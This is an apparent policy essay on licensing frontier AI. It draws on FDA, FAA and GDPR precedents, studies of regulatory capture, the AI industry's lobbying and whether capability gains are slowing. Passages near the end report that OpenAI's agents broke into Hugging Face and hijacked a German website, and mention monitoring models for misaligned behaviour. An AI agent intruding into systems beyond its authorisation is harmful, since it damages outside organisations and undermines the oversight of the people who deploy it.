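Aircraft manufacturing is a less encouraging precedent for AI licensing than the airline industry. An airline can start with a few leased planes that are already certified, but a company that wants to build large jets has to design one and get it certified. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large jets. The enormous cost of designing a jet might have produced this duopoly without any regulation, so the duopoly does not show that certification excludes competitors. But a frontier AI developer resembles a jet maker more than an airline, so the wave of new airlines after 1978 is weak evidence that new AI developers would flourish under an FAA-style regime.

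### Medicines

In medicine, as in most proposals for AI approval, a regulator decides whether each product can go on sale. The American system grew out of a disaster in 1937, when a company sold a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* compares the present state of AI to the months before that disaster. In 1938 Congress required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and gave the agency 60 days to refuse.

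That law prevented a much larger disaster about two decades later. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The United States had 17 known cases because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it. Congress responded by passing the amendments of 1962, even though the safety test of 1938 had already kept thalidomide off the American market. The amendments lengthened the review to 180 days and made companies prove that a drug is effective as well as safe.

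*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) is the best-known attempt to measure the cost of the new requirement. Peltzman built a model that matched the number of new drugs before 1962 and used it to estimate how many would have appeared without the change in the law. His estimate was 41 new chemical compounds a year, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a page from a campaign against FDA regulation. The actual average was 16 a year between 1963 and 1970, down from 42 in the previous twelve years. Peltzman concluded that patients lost far more from the absence of effective drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and he put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases.

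Several objections weaken that conclusion but don't refute it. FDA officials argued that important medicines kept arriving and that the missing drugs were mostly minor variations on existing ones. There is only limited support for this, since new chemical compounds fell by 62%, almost as much as the 68% fall in new combinations and other less original products. A better objection is that other things changed besides the law. Pharmaceutical research also became less productive in Britain during the 1960s, though the decline there was smaller, and after thalidomide many companies would have tested their drugs more carefully whatever the law said. Peltzman's estimate of the amendments' effect also includes the effects of any other changes after 1962 that his model left out.

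The harm that a regulator prevents is also hard to count. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes a dispute over whether the FDA approved drugs too readily or rejected them too readily. It notes that neither the risks nor the benefits of a drug can be known precisely, and that weighing them requires value judgements. The essay says that policymakers gave studies such as Peltzman's an "exceedingly chilly" reception. A frontier AI regulator would have the same trouble defending itself, because developers would be angry about every delayed model and the regulator could not count the victims it had saved by preventing a catastrophe.

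Peltzman's study is mainly about innovation and does not show which companies were hurt most. Lacy Glenn Thomas found in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) that FDA regulation severely reduced the research productivity of smaller American companies. The largest companies' productivity fell only moderately, and they gained more in sales from weaker competition than they lost. This is probably the strongest evidence from any approval system for the critics' first premise, and it closely matches the theory of raising rivals' costs.

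Governments can also ease approval rules, which can bring more firms into a market. *Peltzman Revisited*, a more recent analysis, examines changes in 2017 that lowered US regulatory barriers to making generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of medicines no longer under patent. Many more manufacturers entered and prices fell. The paper estimates that the new competition discouraged some innovation, but that consumers' gains outweighed this loss. It also finds very large net benefits from the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. Both results suggest that some of the burden of approval comes from procedures that a government can change while still requiring tests.

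### Why established firms may get faster approvals

A regulator can approve large companies' products faster without having been captured by them, as Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, showed in *Protection without Capture* (2004). In his model, a regulator is unsure how dangerous a product is. It learns more by waiting and worries about its reputation if it approves something harmful, but patients press for a decision. The first treatment for a disease tends to get a quick decision because patients have no alternative. Later products face less pressure and wait longer, even if they are better. Older and larger producers can also have an advantage because the regulator has more experience with them and is more certain about what they submit.

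This kind of advantage would be difficult to remove from AI licensing. An examiner who has tested five models from one developer will understand its methods and know whether its past claims were accurate, so its sixth application should take less time than an entrant's first. Rules against lobbying would not prevent this, because the entrant would wait longer even if the examiner acted reasonably.

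Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first high-risk medical device in a new category spent 34% longer in review than the devices that followed it, or about 7.2 extra months. Stern estimated that a delay of this length cost upwards of 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to be first in a category, as one would expect if they find it harder to pay for the wait.

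She also found that the novelty of the technology explained little of the delay, but that approval times fell meaningfully once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a category. It seems that the first applicant had to wait while the agency worked out what to ask for, and that later applicants benefited from that work.

In frontier AI, the pioneers would usually be the incumbents. OpenAI or Anthropic would probably be the first to submit a model with a new dangerous ability, and would have to wait while the regulator designed a test for it. The test would already exist when a follower submitted a similar model, so Stern's evidence suggests that approval could help followers catch up. But approval would help incumbents against an entrant with an unusual design, such as a new training method that the standard tests did not fit, because that entrant would be the pioneer and would have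 less money to survive the delay. Published tests would help in both cases, unlike the government's current classified benchmark.

### Whether approval makes buyers trust a product

Passengers cannot inspect an aircraft's engines and patients cannot test a drug, so official approval may persuade them to buy from a company they have never heard of. Carpenter, Justin Grimmer and Eric Lomazoff set out this possibility in a 2010 model of approval and consumer confidence. If it does, the cost of approval buys entrants some of the trust that established companies already have through their reputations.

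Rose's account of air crashes suggests that buyers punish careless firms only briefly. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about one in three passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 on the routes studied avoided it for the first two weeks. Within eight weeks, bookings were back to within 10% of their earlier level. Shareholders reacted more strongly to a 1979 crash. The manufacturer lost about a tenth of its market value within four days and another tenth when the FAA grounded the aircraft, but most other accidents affected manufacturers much less. An official check can protect customers in a way that reputation does not when they forget crashes this quickly.

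Approval could help a new AI developer sell to hospitals, banks and other cautious customers. But the dangers that motivate frontier licensing fall mainly on people who never bought the model. A customer who wants help with a cyberattack would not mind that a model lacked approval, and might prefer it. With medicines, by contrast, the person who takes the risk is usually the one who hopes to benefit. Harm to outsiders makes the case for official control of AI stronger than the case for controlling drugs of doubtful effectiveness, the subject of Peltzman's study.

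### An FDA for AI

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) make the most careful comparison between drug approval and AI in *An FDA for AI?*. They describe approval regulation as compulsory tests combined with a regulator's power to refuse. The threat of refusal gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would, and in the way the regulator prefers. Most of the cost therefore comes from the required experiments, and relatively little from the agency's decision. A legal deadline for the decision, like the 60 days in the American AI Security Act, would not reduce the cost of the experiments.

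Drug companies make most of their profit from their newest products, so they will soon need another approval and usually cooperate to keep the regulator's trust. Frontier developers are in a similar position, since they release new models often and older ones quickly lose value. An entrant with one product has less to lose from a bad relationship with the regulator, so the regulator might reasonably trust it less.

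Drug approval depends on conditions that Carpenter and Ezell think frontier AI often fails to meet. The FDA knows what it is approving, because a molecule stays the same after approval. It knows which companies are developing drugs and can see that they are running trials. It also knows most of the ways a drug can do harm. Researchers have studied liver damage for decades, for example, and can estimate its probability from a trial with enough patients.

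An AI model is harder to define as a product. Its developer can update it, and other companies can retrain it or connect it to new tools, so responsibility is spread among many firms. The harms may involve Knightian uncertainty, where nobody knows enough to assign a probability, and may spread from one system or user to another. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that approval regulation would suit AI poorly if a government applied it simplistically, but they do not reject it permanently. They expect that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI rules could solve some of the problems.

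*Certified Safe* is more hopeful, because developers build frontier models in fairly standard stages and only a few companies can afford to do so. It proposes that the regulator authorise training, agree on requirements while training continues, and check the results before release. But it lists writing complete safety requirements and designing reliable experiments to show that a model meets them among its unsolved problems. Its optimism rests more on the structure of the industry than on the quality of the tests. If the tests are poor, entrants would bear the cost of an approval process that does little to make the public safer.

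Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may be workable partly because a drug regulator has a manageable number of companies to watch, though they say this is unproven. If they are right, a regime that begins with five frontier developers would become harder to run with fifty. The regulator would then have its own reasons to be wary of newcomers, even if no incumbent lobbied it.

### Broad rules without a licence

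A rule can reduce competition without requiring anyone to get permission. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires no license to operate, but it imposes duties on almost every company that handles personal data, with heavy fines for violations.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied the GDPR's effect on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the regulation caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimated that app use and the benefit to consumers would both be about a third lower in the long run. This estimate leaves out the value of better privacy, so it doesn't show whether the law was worthwhile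 overall.

Little of this applies to rules that cover only frontier developers. Many of the lost apps came from individuals and tiny firms, and even a small legal burden could be decisive for them. The revenue thresholds in the American bills would exempt such firms. The app study is better evidence against rules for every company that adapts or sells an AI model, a large group that includes many small firms.

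A second study, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023), found that large vendors gained market share for a while after the GDPR took effect. It followed more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside vendors that provided them with services such as advertising and audience measurement. One week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15% for visitors from the EU. The websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which regulators had examined most closely.

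In that case the websites, as customers, decided which vendors to drop. AI companies could lose business in the same way even if the law exempted them. A bank worried about liability for the models it used might choose a supplier that had passed an official review over a small exempt developer without one. The exemption would save the developer the cost of compliance but leave it without the certificate that cautious customers had come to expect.

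## The evidence on who shapes AI rules, and to what end

When critics of licensing say that incumbents shape the rules for frontier AI, they usually mean that large developers ask for strict rules to keep competitors out. Research on AI lobbying has mostly found companies trying instead to make the rules too weak to constrain them. People often confuse the two accusations, although evidence for one can count against the other.

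### Two opposite kinds of capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, say that regulatory capture occurs only when industry influence produces a policy that harms the public interest. Lobbying alone is not enough, because it may fail or lead to a good law.

This definition covers two opposite outcomes. In exclusionary capture, companies obtain heavy rules that their rivals cannot easily meet. Stigler had this kind in mind, and Wei and colleagues say most commentators on AI do too. In weak-rule capture, companies obtain rules too light to protect the public, or no rules at all.

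A company seeking weak rules should leave a different lobbying record from one seeking to exclude rivals. The first would oppose binding duties, offer voluntary commitments instead, and ask legislators to raise thresholds so that the law covers fewer of its models. The second would ask for permits, or for tests it can already pass, and would want the rules to cover smaller developers and open-weight models without exemptions.

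These details are better evidence of a company's motives than its general stance on regulation. A company that sincerely feared its own technology would also support strict rules, and one that opposed a bill might just think it was badly written. A company can also ask for light duties on itself and heavy ones on others in the same law.

### What policy experts said in interviews

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews about industry influence on American AI policy. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former. Five were with researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with experts in the EU and Britain. The team did not contact anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. It kept the interviews anonymous so the experts could discuss the policy process in more depth.

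The interviewer asked what companies wanted from AI policy, then showed each expert a list of ways in which an industry can influence government and asked which mattered most. These were the main answers:

| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meet policymakers directly, at private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
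| Academic capture | Shape research through funding, jobs and access to computing | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Rely on the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence coverage through sponsorship, events and contacts | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give campaign money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |

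Much of the agenda-setting consisted of arguments against regulation, such as the claim that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China. Some experts thought companies also set the agenda by publishing their own safety policies, which then became the starting point for legislation. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than officials. As an example of information management, one expert pointed out how little OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models.

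According to a count that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. Industry also accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held that year.

Most of the experts worried that this influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, and at least two were doubtful. One said developers had no reason to seek such protection yet, because they had not turned their models into successful products. Another said regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

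The argument about products is out of date. By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, so they have valuable positions to protect. The argument about training costs still holds for ordinary compliance expenses, but not for a licence that a regulator can refuse, because an entrant with a billion dollars would still need the regulator's approval.

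The former staffer also explained how a large company might exclude competitors by asking lawmakers to require what it already does. The company would avoid new spending, and its competitors would have to match it. This strategy is milder than demanding a licence and harder to detect.

Most of the experts did not believe industry had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues caution readers against concluding that it had. They did not choose their experts at random, and they looked only for harmful influence. Fifteen of the 17 experts reported agenda-setting, but that count doesn't measure how often agenda-setting changed a law. The ready-made list may also have prompted some of the answers. And in early 2024 no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI, so the experts were partly guessing how companies would behave once such rules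 existed.

### Other research on capture

A larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), also found mostly attempts to weaken rules. It listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

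The figure of 249 is limited evidence of capture. The list of mechanisms includes disregarding existing laws, which a company can do without influencing anyone who makes them. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles the researchers collected among themselves, but in only 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Two people labelled each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 before settling their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and their study is more useful as a catalogue of tactics.

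The philosopher Thomas Metcalf is more concerned about exclusion. In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, published in *AI & Society* in August 2025, he argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, by which he means powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, he warns that captured safety rules could entrench incumbents and create unjust barriers for smaller developers, and he finds existing proposals for preventing this inadequate.

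*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper on the same danger, cites Metcalf for three conditions that make an industry prone to capture: rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the companies, and concentrated resources. Frontier AI meets all three. But these conditions make both kinds of capture more likely. Developers could persuade a regulator that depends on them for expertise to adopt a rule that is too weak, or one that only those developers can meet. Metcalf's article is an argument for caution, but we have to look at companies' lobbying to find out which kind of rule they have wanted.

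### The EU's AI Act

OpenAI lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger regulation, according to documents reported in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). The draft law placed its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper arguing that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk by itself, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023). Google and Microsoft had similarly lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on companies that put AI to high-risk uses, rather than on the often larger companies that build general-purpose models.

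According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*, OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that the draft had changed substantially since then. OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, so it could have changed its mind in between. But within days of that testimony, Altman also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, a remark he soon withdrew.

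The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves. It gave developers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, and OpenAI had encouraged the creation of that category. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* concludes that the lobbying succeeded. It may have, but several large companies wanted the same result, and legislators may have had their own reasons.

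This lobbying fits weak-rule capture, but it would also have shifted a burden to other firms. A small company selling recruitment software built on GPT-3 would have had duties that OpenAI had escaped. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) use a game-theoretic model in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* to show that such an arrangement can make AI less safe. Under badly designed minimum standards, the developer of the base model can do less safety work itself and rely on the work required of the companies that adapt it. However, the small companies in this example are OpenAI's customers, while critics of licensing worry mainly about its competitors.

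Competitors lobbied for light rules too. Wei and colleagues report that Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a shareholder in and adviser to the French start-up Mistral, pushed for a provision that would have exempted the company from some of the act's requirements. One of their interviewees also described industry attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and raise the compute thresholds. Large developers that wanted the rules to cover smaller ones would have asked for a narrow exemption and low thresholds.

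### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have applied almost entirely to large developers. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They would not have needed a licence, but the state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the rules and caused serious harm.

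OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. Meta, which released the weights of its models, argued that the bill would discourage others from doing so.

Anthropic took a middle position. In July it offered to support the bill if Wiener made changes, including dropping a planned state agency and letting the state sue over actual harm instead of penalising developers in advance for inadequate plans. Wiener accepted several of the requests. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the revised bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that he was not certain.

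Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then new to frontier AI, said that California should probably pass the bill. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, opposed it on behalf of small companies. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous in sensitive uses.

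Three of the largest developers fought a safety bill, and Anthropic got its enforcement softened. None of them seems to have regarded the bill as valuable protection, but they had little to gain from it because it exempted most of their smaller competitors and would have bound few other companies. Their opposition is therefore not evidence of how they would respond to a licence that their challengers also had to obtain.

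### Political spending in 2025 and 2026

Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) reports that after President Trump returned to office, the leading AI companies stopped "begging for regulation" and began to promote policies for growth and for beating China. In March 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent the White House the company's proposals for a national AI plan (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws, as we would expect from a company seeking weak rules. It also asked for bans on Chinese-made models that it considered a security risk. That request is closer to an attempt to exclude competitors, since DeepSeek and other Chinese developers were competing with OpenAI by giving their models away. A ban might be justified on security grounds, but it would still remove some of OpenAI's rivals.

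Large sums also went into elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It opposes a patchwork of state AI rules, and the first politician it said it would try to defeat was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections.

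Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Going by these announcements, the industry put much more money into resisting new rules than into obtaining them.

The spending also shows why it is risky to assume that incumbents share one position, or even that a single company has one. OpenAI's president helped fund a campaign against the sponsor of the RAISE Act, but OpenAI now lists that act among the state laws it supports.

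### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

The best-known accusation of exclusionary capture came on 14 October 2025, when Sacks, then still at the White House, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said it was mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described his fear of the technology. In 2026 Sacks extended the charge to the leading companies' calls for a slower pace and to the evaluators they wanted to involve.

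Amodei replied a week later in a public statement. He said that SB 53, the California disclosure law that Anthropic had endorsed, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them.

The exemption is a good answer for ordinary start-ups but a less complete one for a company trying to reach the frontier. Under SB 53, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish some information about it and report serious safety incidents, whatever its revenue. A developer with revenue below the threshold avoids only the heavier duties, though it doesn't need anyone's permission to proceed. Amodei's point about customers is weaker, because a company can want many start-ups to buy its model and very few to build a competing one.

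Sacks exaggerated Anthropic's part in state legislation. State legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2025, many on subjects such as deepfakes and hiring, which have little to do with frontier safety. To show that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture, he would also need evidence that it sought rules that burdened its rivals more than itself. Its requests over SB 1047 are evidence against this. Its long-standing support for restricting chip exports to China fits his accusation better, since those restrictions hold back Chinese developers. But Amodei defends them on national security grounds, and they do not affect American entrants.

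Those who allege capture have interests too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and investors, such as Andreessen Horowitz, whose complaints about capture serve their own business. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and light rules suit many of the start-ups that venture capitalists fund. A business interest does not make Sacks wrong about Anthropic, or Anthropic wrong about AI.

### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

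On 9 September 2026, OpenAI moved much closer to Anthropic's position. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, urged Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements before it adjourned in December. He asked for common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and compulsory incident reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, says the request included "pre-deployment evaluation gates", which would bring it close to pre-deployment approval. Lehane's essay does not ask for a licence, but it does ask governments to set shared standards for when development should slow down or stop, which a disclosure law could not enforce.

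News organisations treated this as a reversal, as in Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026). NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported that OpenAI had earlier lobbied against some of the four California bills it now endorsed. Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in what models could do. OpenAI was also under pressure because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download.

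OpenAI gave up little by making some of the endorsements. Newsom signed two of the four bills on the day of the announcement. One of them, SB 813, creates a process for recognising independent assessors but does not require developers to hire any (Diario TI, *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada*, 2026).

NDTV reported that critics close to the White House said the companies wanted rules to protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. Lehane's essay gives that charge only limited support, because he asks for nearly the opposite of what a company trying to shut out small or open competitors would want. He writes that the requirements should apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and leave out start-ups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. He also says they should not become a way to restrict open-weight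 models or entrench incumbents.

But he also wants the duties to depend on what a model can do. A small company would therefore lose its exemption once its model caught up with the frontier, which is when it would begin to threaten OpenAI. This has a good safety reason, since a dangerous model is no less dangerous when a small company makes it. Still, the exemption helps companies that do not compete with OpenAI more than those that do.

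The essay also fits the strategy that the former congressional staffer described. Lehane writes that OpenAI monitors everything its Astra model does, including its written reasoning, and requires the model to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. He also says the law should require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI therefore already does much of what it wants to make compulsory. This doesn't establish its motive, because a company that sincerely thought monitoring essential would also adopt it first and recommend it to others.

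Support for a rule that hurts the company would be more informative. Lehane backs one such rule, which would require developers to promptly notify any organisation whose protected systems their models had broken into and accessed or damaged. The Business Times reported that OpenAI officials kept quiet for weeks after learning that the company's agents had hijacked a German website. In 2026, a strict duty to notify would probably have embarrassed OpenAI more than most of its competitors.

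### How safety advocates reply

Safety advocates often answer the charge of capture by noting that large developers have usually fought binding rules. The record in Brussels, in Sacramento and in campaign spending up to 2025 supports them. Some opponents of regulation agree. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator for AI, concedes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades, though they have often turned existing regulations to their advantage. Its greater concern is that other groups, such as lawyers, teachers and the health industry, might use an AI regulator to protect their work from automation, which would hurt both incumbent AI developers and new entrants.

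The labs' turn toward regulation in 2026 weakens this reply, because OpenAI and Anthropic are now both asking for binding rules. Their earlier opposition shows only that they expected the rules then proposed to do them more harm than good. That expectation can change as a company grows, hires more safety staff and gains a lead worth defending. A sincere company would also have had reason to change its mind, because the companies' own models had meanwhile broken into other organisations' systems, so the turn does not prove that they want to shut out competitors. Past lobbying is therefore good evidence about the laws that governments passed or rejected up to 2025, but poor evidence about any that Congress may write in 2027 with both companies' help.

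A second reply, which is often true, is that many advocates have nothing to gain from regulation. Jacob Coxon, for example, quit his job as an Anthropic researcher in September 2026 and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", according to NDTV. Public concern can also explain why people want rules, without an industry campaign. The R Street Institute cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and 25% rated its benefits as high.

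Some advocates, however, have financial interests at stake. Organisations that test models would get more work if testing became compulsory. Dustin Moskovitz, who has funded much of the AI safety field, was an early investor in Anthropic. The sincerity of the other advocates, like that of Yandle's Baptists, is not evidence of how a licence would affect competition.

Advocates also say that a company's motive does not refute what it says about risk. They are right, but motive does affect how far we should trust a claim that outsiders cannot check. Developers know much more about their models than anyone else, and the way they withhold or select information came up in nine of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues. If a developer says that an unreleased model is too dangerous for others to build, independent experts need to test the model before a legislature relies on the claim. The break-in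 at Hugging Face is stronger evidence than such a claim, because it had a victim outside OpenAI.

A company's motive matters again when legislators choose a remedy, because several rules might reduce the same real danger, and the company would have reason to recommend the one its rivals would find hardest to meet.

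## What a slowdown in capability gains would be, and whether there is one

The other two premises turn on whether AI progress slows, and people use the word "slowdown" for at least four different things.

### Four meanings of "slowdown"

Some people use "slowdown" to mean that a given increase in pretraining computation now improves a model less than it used to. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text, and for years developers improved their models largely by using more computation for it.

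A capability plateau goes further, with the best new models little better than the last ones, whichever methods developers try. The argument that slower progress weakens the case for licensing depends on a plateau, because it assumes that the danger has stopped growing. That danger comes from what a model can do, however its developer trained it.

"Slowdown" can also refer to slow adoption in the economy, where companies and hospitals may take years to put a new model to work. That would delay both the benefits of AI and any job losses, but it would do little about the dangers that motivate licensing, because a criminal can use a model on the day of its release.

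Finally, developers can slow down on purpose, or a government can make them. Amodei has called for a voluntary slowdown, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported and President Trump opposed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A pause could keep the best scores flat for a year, but that wouldn't show that further gains were out of reach. The danger could start growing again as soon as the pause ended.

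### Why weaker pretraining does not imply a plateau

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, and GPT-5, released that August, show how models can keep improving even when returns from pretraining disappoint. Earlier generations of GPT had each used roughly a hundred times more computation than the one before. Had GPT-5 followed that pattern, its pretraining would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by the research organisation Epoch AI.

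Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. After pretraining, a model goes through post-training, in which it can practise on problems and learn from its successes. From about September 2024, new post-training techniques produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering. Epoch estimated, very roughly, that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining would now need $20 million, with post-training unchanged at $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have needed more experiments, data and time, and it was under competitive pressure to release something.

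Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and development probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 is not evidence that progress has become cheap.

GPT-5 was, however, a much better model than GPT-4.5. On the Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from the results of many benchmarks, GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. The 12.4-point gain is slightly larger than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which took almost two years.

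It isn't clear that pretraining had stopped working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a post in tmychow's personal newsletter, used eight of Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how much pretraining should help, and found that GPT-4.5 did as well as expected or better. Eight models from one company are weak evidence, but the result fits Epoch's account, in which developers turned to post-training because it improved models more for the same resources.

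In September 2025, Epoch thought post-training could not keep growing at that pace for much more than a year, because once it takes up much of the budget, tripling it means nearly tripling the whole budget. Epoch predicted that OpenAI would return to larger training runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, credits "big bets across pre-training" among other things, which is consistent with the prediction but doesn't show how much computation OpenAI used. These shifts matter for laws based on FLOP counts, but they don't show whether the best models have stopped improving.

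### August 2025

Many people nevertheless took GPT-5 as a sign that AI had stalled. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry's claims, called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the writer Cal Newport asked whether AI was about as good as it would be for a while. In January, Altman had been confident about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reported that by August he was saying the term was not useful.

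Officials drew conclusions too. On 9 August, two days after the release, David Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", meaning predictions of a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself and leave every rival behind. He pointed out that the leading models were instead "clustering around similar performance benchmarks" and that companies kept overtaking one another. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the passage. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

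Sacks acknowledged strong improvement in the same post, so he was not describing a plateau. His evidence concerned the gap between companies, which can stay small even as they all improve faster. He also warned that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Krishnan made a stronger claim with less evidence, since one model's failure to amaze people is a weak basis for predicting how the next few will perform.

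Sacks concluded that five American companies were competing hard at the frontier, and he thought this was good for the country. His quoted remarks do not mention licences. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would pick up the story of an inevitable slowdown and that preparing for powerful AI would come to seem less urgent. When Sacks attacked the idea of an AI regulator a year later, his main arguments were about queues and China, and they would apply whether progress was fast or slow.

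Epoch's figures help explain why GPT-5 was a disappointment. It scored 24 points more than GPT-4 but only 2.5 more than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. People who expected another leap like the one to GPT-4 had already seen most of it in smaller releases. GPT-5 lies almost exactly on the trend line that Epoch later fitted to the record-setting models of 2024–26.

### What the measurements have shown since

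The best public models have continued to improve at about the same pace. These are some of the models that held the highest score on Epoch's index when they came out:

| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

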